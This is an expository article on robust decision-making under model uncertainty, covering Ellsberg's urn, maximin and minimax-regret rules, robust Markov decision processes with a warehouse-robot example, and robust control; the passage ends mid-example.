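# Robust decision-making under model uncertainty and the exploitation of learned world models

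## What does it mean to choose a policy when the model may be wrong?

Robust decision-making under model uncertainty is the study of how to choose well when the model behind the choice may be mistaken. Statisticians and economists began studying the problem in the mid-twentieth century. More recently, it has arisen in machine learning, where some agents plan inside simulators learned from data. These simulators contain errors, and an agent searching for plans with high simulated scores tends to exploit the errors that inflate those scores.

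Suppose a wheeled robot carries crates across a warehouse. Its owner has months of logs from an older, cautious controller and wants a better one, but will not let the robot learn by trial and error among the shelves. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of problem, in which a learner must extract a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, without further trials. This is appealing where new experience is expensive or dangerous to collect, and the paper gives robotics, healthcare and autonomous driving as examples. One approach is to build a simulator from the logs and train the robot in it.

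### The robot and its simulator

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot stands, how fast it moves, what it carries), a set of actions (the motor commands), a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition model. The transition model, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it can be partly random.

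If the robot follows policy π and the transition model is P, it collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The value of the policy under that model is the expected discounted sum of those rewards:

V(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead the planner looks. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ). This is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

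The value V(π, P) depends on the policy π and the model P. The difficulty is that the robot will earn V(π, P*), where P* is the true dynamics of the warehouse, but the planner can only compute V(π, P) for models it has.

A world model is a transition model learned from data and used as a simulator for planning or training. It is typically a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and it is trained to maximize the likelihood of the logged transitions. Running a policy inside the world model produces a simulated trajectory, or rollout. Each step starts from the state the model predicted at the previous step, so an early error carries into every later step.

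Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that logged data determine a transition model at the state-action pairs they contain and leave it undefined elsewhere. A trained network still returns predictions for the other pairs. If the old controller never drove a loaded cart over the loading ramp, many transition models fit the log equally well and differ only in their predictions about loaded carts on ramps. The set of models that the planner treats as possible is called its uncertainty set.

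In practice the set is often an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task, usually on the same data with different random seeds. The members' disagreement at a given state and action is the spread of their predictions, which Ni and colleagues measure as the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions.

### Chance and ignorance

The robot can choose between two policies for a delivery. It can take the long route through the aisles, which the logs cover well, for a value of 1, or it can take the ramp. A loaded crossing is worth 12 if it goes well and −8 if the wheels slip and the crates fall. (These numbers are invented, and a single delivery needs no discounting.) Under model A, the wheels slip on 10 percent of crossings, so the ramp has a value of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10. Under model B, they slip on 70 percent, so the value is 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.

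There are two kinds of uncertainty here. The environment is random, so even a planner with the exact slip rate could not predict whether the next crossing would succeed. The planner also does not know whether the rate is 10 percent or 70 percent. This ignorance of the dynamics is called epistemic uncertainty in machine learning. Observing a hundred loaded crossings would remove nearly all of it, but the outcome of each crossing would still be random.

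Medical treatment involves the same mixture of randomness and model uncertainty, with higher stakes. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who plans treatment with a model estimated from patient records. Outcomes are random even for a well-understood patient. Limited data also leave the transition probabilities uncertain, and the particular patient may respond differently from the average one. A policy optimised for the single estimated model can therefore perform much worse than that model predicts.

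Economists draw a closely related distinction between risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, and ambiguity, where the decision-maker is unsure which probabilities are right. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. There is a serious argument that it makes no difference to action. People will bet on nearly anything, and if their bets are orderly enough, an observer can work out the probabilities they are acting on, even when those probabilities aren't based on statistics. The statistician Leonard Savage turned this into a theory, which says that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they had one probability distribution and maximised the expected value of utility, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Such a person would treat ignorance about the ramp as more risk.

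*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard counterexample. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you choose between a bet that pays $100 if it is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. You then choose, with the same urn, between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow.

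Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Each choice seems sensible because it picks the bet with known odds (one in three for red, two in three for black-or-yellow). But no single set of probabilities is consistent with both. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a state where two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. In each pair, the two bets pay the same if yellow is drawn.

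Ellsberg acknowledged that this was thin evidence about human behaviour, since he had collected the answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". More interestingly, he observed that a number of sophisticated people decided to keep their choices after being shown the conflict with the axioms and thinking it over. Savage himself was among them, at least when Ellsberg last asked. This makes the pattern hard to dismiss as an arithmetic mistake, though it does not prove that a robot should choose the same way.

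Ellsberg also described the state of knowledge that produces this pattern, and his description fits the warehouse fairly well. You know that exactly a third of the balls in the urn are red, which leaves you with a family of distributions rather than a single one. Red is at 1/3, black is at some λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow is at 2/3 − λ. Further draws would shrink the family. Similarly, the robot's logs rule out many transition models but still leave a set of possible ones.

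### Three rules on one table

Different rules for choosing a policy can give different answers for the same set of models. The table below lists the values of the robot's two policies and the quantities each rule compares.

| Policy | Value under A | Value under B | Worst value | Expected value if A has probability p | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
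| Safe (aisles) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Risky (ramp) | 10 | −2 | −2 | 12p − 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

**Expected value.** The planner gives model A a probability p and model B the remaining 1 − p. The risky policy then has an expected value of 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2, which exceeds 1 when p is above 1/4. For a single delivery, the planner treats ignorance about which model is right exactly like chance. At p = 1/4, the average slip rate is 55 percent, and the planner acts as if it knew the rate was 55 percent. Ni and colleagues call this attitude ambiguity-neutral.

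The comparison changes over many deliveries because the robot can learn as it goes. Ni and colleagues show this with a toy problem, a slot machine with two arms. The log contained only pulls of one arm, which paid out half the time. They trained an ensemble of reward models on the log, and the models' predictions disagreed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the familiar one. An agent with a heavy enough penalty for disagreement stuck to the familiar arm in every test. An agent trained for the best average result over the ensemble tried the unseen arm, then settled on whichever arm paid better. Over 100 pulls, it earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unseen arm was worse and clearly more when the unseen arm was better. However, this setup favors experimenting, because a bad pull loses only one payout and the agent can switch back at once, whereas a delivery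 robot can't undo the damage if a crate falls off a ramp.

**Maximin** picks the policy π whose worst value, the minimum of V(π, P) over all P in the uncertainty set, is highest. The worst values are 1 for safe and −2 for risky, so maximin picks safe. With only two models, you can read the worst case off a table, but finding it over long sequences of steps takes a method called robust dynamic programming.

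Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the rule to a 1939 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed minimising the largest expected loss when no probabilities over the unknown states are available. (This is equivalent to maximising the smallest value, since a loss is a negative value.) By 1945 Wald was treating the problem as a game against Nature. He argued that, since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were hostile, though he did not claim that it is.

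Maximin ignores everything about a policy except its worst case. If the ramp's value were 10,000 under A and remained −2 under B, the robot would still go through the aisles. Rigter and colleagues cite the common complaint that worst-case planning often produces policies so cautious that they do poorly in most of the situations that could arise.

**Minimax regret.** Regret is the value lost under a given model by not using the policy that is best for that model:

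R(π, P) = max over π′ of V(π′, P) − V(π, P)

Under A the best policy is the risky one, which takes the ramp, so the safe policy has a regret of 10 − 1 = 9. Under B the best policy is the safe one, which takes the aisles, so the risky policy has a regret of 1 − (−2) = 3. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the risky one.

Unlike maximin, this rule takes missed gains into account. If the ramp were worth less than 4 under A, the safe policy's regret would fall below 3 and the choice would switch to the aisles. A planner that gives each model a probability of one half would switch at the same point. This rule and equal weighting always agree when there are two policies, two models and no randomising between policies, but they can differ in larger tables.

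Savage gets the credit for minimax regret, although he presented the rule as part of Wald's theory. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) defines loss as the gap between what a person could earn knowing the true state and what the chosen act earns in that state. Wald had used "loss" to mean negative income, which Savage thought indefensible in this setting. Others were already calling the gap "regret", but Savage disliked the name because it is emotionally charged and suggests that people always find out afterwards what they lost. He later criticized the rule itself, listing minimax rules in the preface to the second edition among the ill-founded devices of the frequentist schools of statistics.

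The choice among these rules should depend on what the planner knows and what losses it can tolerate. If evidence supports a p of 0.9, the safe choice seems too cautious. Maximin and minimax regret are appealing when p would have to be made up, because they don't need a probability.

### A worst case over probabilities

None of the three rules, applied in the obvious way, reproduces the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. Expected value cannot, for the reason already given. Maximin, applied to the colour of the ball, ranks all four bets equally because each has a worst payoff of nothing. Minimax regret also ranks the two bets in each pair equally, because they differ only on red and black and the largest regret is $100 for both.

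The result changes if the worst case ranges over the possible compositions of the urn instead of over the single ball. Each bet is then valued at its lowest expected winnings under any composition. The bet on red is worth $33.33 whatever the mix. The bet on black could be worth nothing, since there may be no black balls. Red-or-yellow falls to $33.33 if there are no yellow balls, and black-or-yellow is always worth $66.67. So red beats black and black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow, which is the common pattern of choices.

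The maxmin expected utility rule ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors, which are probability distributions held before seeing the evidence. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) proves that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms if and only if there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors such that the person ranks options by their minimum expected utility over that set.

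Most of the axioms are familiar. Preferences must be complete and transitive, they must not jump abruptly, and an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. The axiom that differs is independence, which takes the place of the sure-thing principle in this framework. In its full form, independence requires that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. A mixture can be as simple as a coin toss that decides which of the two options you get.

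Gilboa and Schmeidler object that full independence leaves out hedging. The bet on black and the bet on yellow from the same urn could each have any chance of winning from 0 to 2/3, and most people are indifferent between them. If a fair coin decides which bet you hold, you win half the time when the ball is black and half the time when it is yellow, so your chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Somebody who dislikes ambiguity can reasonably prefer the coin toss to either bet. Full independence forbids this preference because it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as each of them.

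So they weaken independence, requiring it only when the third option h is constant, meaning that it gives the same prospects in every state. Mixing in a constant option provides no hedge, so it gives no reason to reverse a preference. They also add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either.

For the robot, maxmin expected utility lies between expected value and maximin. Suppose the engineers will say only that model A has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The risky policy's lowest expected value is then 12 × 0.2 − 2 = 0.4, which is less than the safe policy's value of 1, so the rule selects the safe policy. If a few test crossings raise the bottom of the range to 0.3, the lowest value becomes 1.6 and the rule selects the risky policy. The rule is equivalent to expected value when the range is a single point and to maximin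 when it runs from 0 to 1.

A learned simulator's transition model is a collection of probabilities, and V(π, P) is an expectation. A planner that maximises its worst-case value over a set of transition models is therefore maximising a minimum expected utility, with the models as the priors. Ni and colleagues write the objective of cautious offline reinforcement learning in this form. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their axioms support Wald's rule when the set consists of the possible distributions in a statistical problem.

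However, the theorem doesn't determine which transition models a robot designer should include in the set of distributions for a particular warehouse. It shows only that a person who chooses in a certain way acts as if they had some such set, which describes their preferences.

### The rule and the set

How to choose a policy given a set of models is a separate question from whether the set contains the true model, and a planner can do well on either one and still fail on the other.

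If the true dynamics P* are in the uncertainty set, maximin guarantees that the policy will earn at least its worst value over the set, because P* is one of the models the minimum is taken over. The guarantee doesn't hold if P* is outside the set. Suppose the warehouse resurfaced its aisles after the logs ended, and a loaded cart now skids there too, so the safe policy is really worth −5. Its value is 1 under both models A and B, so maximin still picks the aisles, with a calculated worst case of 1, and the robot earns −5. Minimax regret has the same weakness because it also considers only models in the set.

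Enlarging the set of models helps up to a point, but if the set includes every conceivable mishap, every policy has a disastrous worst case and maximin can't choose between them. How large the set should be depends on the evidence, not on the choice of decision rule. Rigter and colleagues represent uncertainty by a finite collection of complete models. They don't need probabilities over these models, but they do require the collection to cover the possibilities adequately.

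The problem is older than machine learning. Manski (2020) recounts that the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, at about the time Wald was developing his theory, struggled to work out what it means for decisions that models can at most approximate reality. The members of a learned ensemble usually train on the same log, so they share its gaps. How much their predictions differ in those gaps depends on how the networks were initialised and how they happen to generalise. In the slot-machine experiment, the predictions for the unseen arm differed widely, which was fortunate for the agent. On the resurfaced aisles, the members would all be wrong but would agree closely, because the old logs cover those aisles well.

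## How does a planner find the best policy for the worst model in a set?

With two policies and two models, a planner can find the maximin policy by filling in a table. This quickly becomes infeasible as the problem grows. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, roughly 10⁶⁰, and an uncertainty set can contain infinitely many models.

The standard method dates from the early 2000s. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming* (journal version 2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the same complaint. People estimate transition probabilities from data, the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in those estimates, and planners were ignoring the errors. Both papers replace the single estimate with a set. A Markov decision process that has an uncertainty set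 𝒫 in place of one transition model is a robust Markov decision process, and its objective is the maximin rule:

max over π of min over P ∈ 𝒫 of V(π, P)

### The robust Bellman equation

Ordinary planning avoids listing policies by working one step at a time. Write V(s) for the value of starting in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

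V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. A planner can solve this equation by value iteration. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, such as zero, uses the equation to compute new values from the guesses, and repeats until the values converge.

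The robust version changes one term. For each state and action, the planner has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and it uses the one with the lowest expected value:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

V(s) is now the best worst-case value the robot can secure from s. Iyengar proves that this recursion gives the true maximin value if the choice of distribution at one state and action doesn't restrict the choice at any other, a condition he calls rectangularity. He says Nilim and El Ghaoui had stated the recursion in an earlier report without proving that it solves the maximin problem, but he credits them with the first efficient algorithms.

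The equation describes a game between the robot and an adversary who wants the robot's total reward to be as low as possible. The robot picks an action, the adversary sees it and picks a distribution from 𝒫(s, a), and chance draws the next state from that distribution. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) liken robust Markov decision processes to zero-sum games of this kind. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) makes the correspondence exact by adding a state for each state-action pair, in which the adversary moves. As with Wald's game against Nature, using this model doesn't require believing that the environment is actually hostile.

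Suppose a loaded cart is at the foot of the ramp and the robot is considering driving up. The cart may reach the top (a state worth 10), stall and roll back (a state worth 5), or lose its crates (a state worth 0). The estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the expected value is 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5.

Let 𝒫(s, a) contain every distribution within an L1 distance of 0.2 from the estimate. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Probability moved from one outcome to another counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the adversary can move at most 0.1. The adversary lowers the robot's expected value most by moving all 0.1 from the best outcome to the worst, whose values differ by 10. The new probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 4 + 1.5 + 0 = 5.5.

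If the robot could instead take a detour with the same immediate reward and a guaranteed value of 6, an ordinary planner would choose the ramp and a robust planner would choose the detour.

The same procedure works for any number of outcomes. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe it as sorting the successor states by their current values and shifting probability in that order. If the allowed distance were 1.2, the adversary could move 0.6 of the probability. The best outcome has a probability of only 0.5, so the last 0.1 would come from the middle one, leaving probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.8 and an expected value of 1. Other kinds of set need other procedures, but these often take little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions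 are, and report the same worst-case complexity as for the ordinary recursion.

Value iteration still converges, for the same reason as in the ordinary case, even though the adversary's best move depends on the current guesses for V and can change from one round to the next. Take two sets of guesses, V and W, that differ by at most d at any state. Under any one distribution, their expected values differ by at most d. Their minima over 𝒫(s, a) also differ by at most d, since the adversary could always answer V with its best move against W and do no more than d worse than it did against W. Maximizing over actions preserves this bound, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the guesses and the true solution by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most 459 rounds, with or without an adversary.

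### From counts to a set

A planner can derive the distance of 0.2 from the amount of data. Suppose the log contains 240 loaded attempts at the ramp, of which 120 reached the top, 72 stalled and 48 lost their crates. These counts give the estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The planner then needs a radius ε large enough that the true distribution probably lies within ε of the estimate.

The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one group of outcomes. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that its share of n independent attempts exceeds its true probability by ε/2 or more with a chance of at most exp(−nε²/2). Three outcomes form six groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all three. The chance that the distance reaches ε is therefore at most 6 exp(−nε²/2).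 With m possible outcomes, 2ᵐ − 2 replaces the 6. Setting this chance equal to a tolerated failure rate δ and solving for ε gives:

ε = √( (2/n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ) )

With m = 3, n = 240 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.20. The table shows how the adversary can shift the ramp's outcome probabilities less as the number of attempts grows and the proportions of outcomes stay the same.

| Logged attempts | Radius at 95% confidence | Worst expected value |
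|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| 240 | 0.20 | 5.5 |
| 960 | 0.10 | 6.0 |

Halving the radius takes four times as much data. With only one or two attempts, the formula gives a radius above 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions. The set then contains every distribution over the three outcomes, so the adversary can choose one in which the crates are certain to fall. A robust planner therefore avoids actions that the old controller rarely tried.

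The 95 percent confidence applies to one state and action. A warehouse with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 such pairs, and if each pair's set may miss the true distribution 5 percent of the time, about 500 sets could miss it. To have 95 percent confidence in all the sets together, the planner can divide δ by 10,000. The radius for 240 attempts then rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and getting it back to 0.20 takes 700 attempts at every pair, which few logs contain.

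Iyengar builds his sets from statistical confidence regions like these, so the designer can choose the confidence level. The calculation needs a list of the possible outcomes and repeated visits to the same state, and it assumes that past and future attempts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A robot whose state is a camera image or a vector of precise joint angles may never see the same state twice, which is one reason people who train neural world models use ensembles instead of counts. Robust control, an older engineering tradition, often replaces the hard boundary with a penalty on the adversary for moving away from the estimate.

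### What the computed value guarantees

The robust policy π inherits the maximin guarantee: if P* lies in 𝒫, then

V(π, P*) ≥ min over P ∈ 𝒫 of V(π, P)

and the right-hand side is the number that the planner computed. With sets built at 95 percent joint confidence, at least 95 percent of the logs that the warehouse might have produced would lead to a set that contains P*, and so to a valid lower limit.

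Even with this guarantee, the robust policy may be far from the best policy for the real warehouse, and the computed value may be far from the real one. For example, a computed value of 1 is consistent with a real value of 50. The guarantee also concerns an average over many runs. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that the usual robust objective guards against ignorance of the model but is neutral towards chance, so it suits a policy that will run many times. A robot that makes one irreplaceable delivery can still drop the crates, even under a model in the planner's set. As on the resurfaced aisles, the guarantee doesn't hold if P* is outside the set, whatever the confidence level.

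### Why the sets have to be rectangular

Under the stronger form of rectangularity, called state-action rectangularity, each state-action pair has its own set 𝒫(s, a), and the adversary can choose from each set independently. Under the weaker form, state rectangularity, the adversary still chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

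The difference matters when a robot reaches two doors and knows that a pallet is blocking exactly one of them. Getting through is worth 1 and being blocked is worth 0. Under state-action rectangularity, the adversary's choice for "left" doesn't restrict its choice for "right", so it can block both doors and every policy has a worst value of 0. Under state rectangularity, the set can be limited to models in which only one door is blocked. A robot that always goes left still has a worst value of 0, but one that tosses a fair coin gets through half the time wherever the pallet is, because the adversary knows the policy but not how the coin will land. This is the same hedge as tossing a coin to choose between the bets on black and yellow from Ellsberg's urn.

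Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that some deterministic policy is always optimal under state-action rectangularity. Under state rectangularity, a planner can still efficiently find an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but the policy may need to randomise. For general sets the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the hardness holds even for convex sets and extends to the seemingly simpler task of finding the worst case for one fixed policy.

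*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction based on 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, to show where the difficulty comes from. A 3-SAT problem lists conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks for true-or-false settings that satisfy all of them. The construction has one model for each condition. The states are the variables in order, and the policy chooses "true" or "false" at each one. A choice that satisfies the model's condition earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Otherwise the run moves to the next variable, and it ends with no reward if no choice satisfies the condition.

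The policy doesn't know which model it faces, so it has to make the same choices under all of them. It earns 1 under every model exactly when its choices solve the puzzle. Lutz and colleagues state their result for minimax regret, which tends to give less conservative policies than maximin. The best possible value here is 1 under each model, so minimising the largest regret and maximising the worst value are the same task. (The result covers deterministic policies that ignore history.)

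If the planner makes this set of models rectangular, the problem becomes easy because the planner has discarded the information that made it hard. The adversary can now switch to a different condition at every variable, always picking one that the current choice fails to satisfy. In almost any such puzzle, every policy then has a worst value of 0, so the answer is useless. An ensemble is also a finite list of complete models, so a planner that lets the adversary switch between members at every step discards the same kind of information.

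### The cost of letting everything go wrong at once

The robust Bellman equation needs rectangularity because the planner solves it backwards. It computes V(s′) once, assuming the worst case for everything after s′, and then finds the worst case at s. If the choices of transition probabilities at different states are linked, the two worst cases may come from models that contradict each other.

Suppose a short route to the loading bay goes up a ramp and down the other side, and the engineers don't know how the new crates are balanced. If the load sits towards the back, the cart slips on 40 percent of climbs and 10 percent of descents. If it sits towards the front, the cart slips on 10 percent of climbs and 40 percent of descents. A delivery is worth 1 if the cart doesn't slip and 0 if it does. The route's value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 under either model.

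Working backwards, the planner first evaluates the descent, where the worst case is a load at the front and the value is 0.6. It then evaluates the climb, where the worst case is a load at the back, and calculates 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The rectangular set therefore includes a cart that is heavy at the back on the way up and at the front on the way down, although no real cart behaves this way. If the aisles offer a value of 0.45, the robust planner sends the robot through them, even though the ramp has a value of 0.54 under both of the models that the engineers think possible. The guarantee still holds, since 0.54 is more than 0.36, but it is too loose to be of much use.

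Rectangular sets are also too pessimistic when there is no physical link between the unknowns, because estimation errors tend to cancel. Suppose a route has 20 segments and the log shows one slip in 100 passes on each, which gives an estimate of 0.2 slips per trip. Each slip rate has a standard error of about 0.01, so a cautious planner might allow each rate to be as high as 0.03. The rectangular worst case is then 0.6 slips per trip, which requires all 20 estimates to be too low by two standard errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 0.01 × √20, or about 0.045. Two standard errors above the estimate is then 0.29 slips per trip, about half the rectangular worst case.

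A planner can make the worst case less pessimistic by limiting how many states may deviate from their estimates. Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a model of this kind, called Lightning Does Not Strike Twice. If at most three segments of the 20-segment route could be worse than estimated, the worst case would be 0.26 slips. But the limit links the states to one another, so the sets are no longer rectangular. Mannor and colleagues found an efficient method for randomised policies when only the rewards are uncertain. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if a single reward, at the end of the process, may deviate.

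Iyengar warned that rectangularity isn't always appropriate, partly because over a long run the adversary could pick a new distribution each time the robot returns to the same state, even though the real transition probabilities don't change. This is the lesser problem. When the robot's policy is fixed, the adversary faces the same choice on every visit and has no reason to vary its answer. Iyengar concluded that the effect isn't serious for such policies, and Meggendorfer and colleagues prove for a large class of problems that an adversary with a memory does no more damage than one without.

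### Faster solvers and better tie-breaks

Recent work has mostly accepted rectangular sets and made better use of them. Meggendorfer and colleagues (AAAI 2025) study problems without discounting, where the objective is total reward or long-run average reward. The convergence argument above fails for these problems because it needs a γ below 1. Existing tools typically stop when the values have nearly stopped changing, but values can change slowly while they are still far from the correct answer.

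Their algorithm runs value iteration from below and from above and stops when the two bounds are nearly equal. The upper bound can get stuck above the true value. Suppose the robot can wait without penalty or leave and collect a reward of 1. If the planner starts with an upper bound of 5, waiting seems to preserve a value of 5, so the bound never comes down. To prevent this, the algorithm merges states among which the robot can circle without penalty and removes the option to circle. This step requires knowing which next states are possible, so that only their probabilities are uncertain.

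They also avoid writing out the whole game. Earlier software listed every corner of each uncertainty set as a possible move for the adversary, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. On a 15-by-15 grid, one such program took 136 seconds and the new one took less than a second. On a 100-by-100 grid, the new program took 6 seconds and the old one hadn't finished after 15 minutes. The paper acknowledges that some of this gap may reflect the programming languages and input formats. The new program's speed was closer to that of PRISM, a mature program for analysing probabilistic systems. On four models the new program took 52 to 88 seconds and PRISM took 25 to 111, but only the new program certifies its answer. It also handles some problems with more than a million states in under a minute, though even a robot described by six numbers, each cut into ten bins, has a million states.

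Abate and colleagues (AAAI 2026) address another weakness, which is that policies with the same worst-case value can perform very differently when conditions are better than the worst case. In their test problem, a robot crosses a slippery grid and can make each move in two ways. One slips with a fixed probability p, and the other with an unknown probability between q and p, where q is lower. In the worst case both slip with probability p, so maximin planning doesn't favor either, although the second can never be worse and may well be better.

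A planner can also require the chosen robust policy to be undominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. Such a policy always exists. To find it, the planner solves the robust problem, keeps only the actions that tie for the best worst-case value, and solves again using the most favourable probabilities instead of the least favourable. If policies still tie, the algorithm compares how quickly their values change as the probabilities move away from the extreme cases.

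In the grid experiments, PRISM chose the better kind of move in 21 to 90 percent of states, depending largely on which kind the input file listed first. With the second pass, the figure was 100 percent every time. The second pass roughly doubled the running time on the smallest grids and added about a tenth on the largest, which had 10,000 states. It seems worth running whenever ties are likely.

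However, the method only breaks exact ties, and Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work. It also can't undo the pessimism of a rectangular set. On the route over the ramp, the planner compares 0.45 with 0.36, which isn't a tie, so the robot still goes through the aisles.

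## How does robust control decide how much model error to guard against?

Robust control often lets an adversary distort the model by any amount but penalizes the distortion, instead of confining the model to an uncertainty set with a hard boundary. The strength of the penalty determines how much model error the planner guards against.

Engineers usually count costs instead of rewards, so the controller (their word for a policy that runs a machine) minimises and the adversary maximises.

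### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

By the 1970s engineers had a standard method called linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus normally distributed noise, and that costs are quadratic. The controller usually can't measure the whole state, so a Kalman filter estimates it by combining noisy measurements with the model. If the model is right, the controller is optimal.

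When the controller can measure every state exactly, this design guarantees that the machine stays stable even if its motors deliver only a little over half the force that the model assumes. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no guarantee of this kind remains once the controller has to rely on the filter.

The proof is a counterexample with two states and one control. The system is unstable whenever the real control is more than 1 + 1/(df) times as strong as the modelled one. Here f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the weight the designer puts on state errors, and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the noise intensity the designer assumes. With q and σ both at 60, d and f are both 10, so a control just over 1 percent stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. Even with q and σ close to zero, the limit is only about 6 percent.

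The trouble comes from the filter, which uses the modelled strength to estimate what the machine is doing. If that strength is wrong, the controller acts on wrong estimates. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design, and suggested making the filter less optimal by adding fictitious noise to its model. The methods that followed are also based on planning for disturbances that nobody has observed.

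### How large an error can the loop survive?

The small-gain theorem gives an exact answer for one broad class of errors. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a set of workshop slides, splits the system into a known part M and an unknown error Δ, each of which feeds its output into the other. Both are stable on their own. The gain of a part, written ‖M‖∞, is the largest factor by which it amplifies a sine wave of any frequency. The combined system is stable if

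‖M‖∞ × ‖Δ‖∞ < 1

Any signal then shrinks each time it travels around the loop, so it dies away. By the theorem's converse, if the designer allows errors with gains larger than 1/‖M‖∞, at least one of them makes the loop unstable, and the proof shows how to construct it.

In one of NASA's examples, the model is accurate to within about 10 percent for slow movements and less accurate for fast ones. A slow controller stays stable under errors up to 3.3 times the size the designer expects. A controller about five times as fast appears stable by a comfortable margin on a traditional measure, but an error 70 percent of the expected size makes it oscillate indefinitely. The faster controller relies more on the model's predictions for fast movements, which are the least accurate.

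When a system has several controls, the theorem can be pessimistic for much the same reason as a rectangular set. It allows for every error below a certain gain, including errors in which a command to one motor affects another, even if the machine cannot behave that way.

### A price on each disturbance

H-infinity control takes its name from this measure of gain. Its aim, as Başar and Bernhard (2008) put it in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, is a controller that performs acceptably for a family of machines under various disturbances. One way to find it is to set up a game. At each step the controller chooses an action u, the adversary adds a disturbance w to the next state, and the adversary pays θw². (Engineers usually write the price as γ², but γ is already the discount factor here.)

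Suppose the machine starts at rest, and the game has a solution when the adversary's penalty is θ per unit of squared disturbance. The adversary's net payoff is then at most zero, so the controller's total cost is at most θ times the total squared disturbance. This bound holds for every disturbance, whatever its probability, and it limits the gain from disturbances to costs to at most √θ. By the small-gain theorem, the system stays stable under any model error that enters as a disturbance and has a gain below 1/√θ. A lower θ therefore protects against larger errors.

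A single step is enough to see how the price changes behaviour. Suppose the warehouse robot is x centimetres from the centre line of an aisle. It steers by u, and the adversary shoves it by w. The robot pays for its final distance from the line and for its steering effort:

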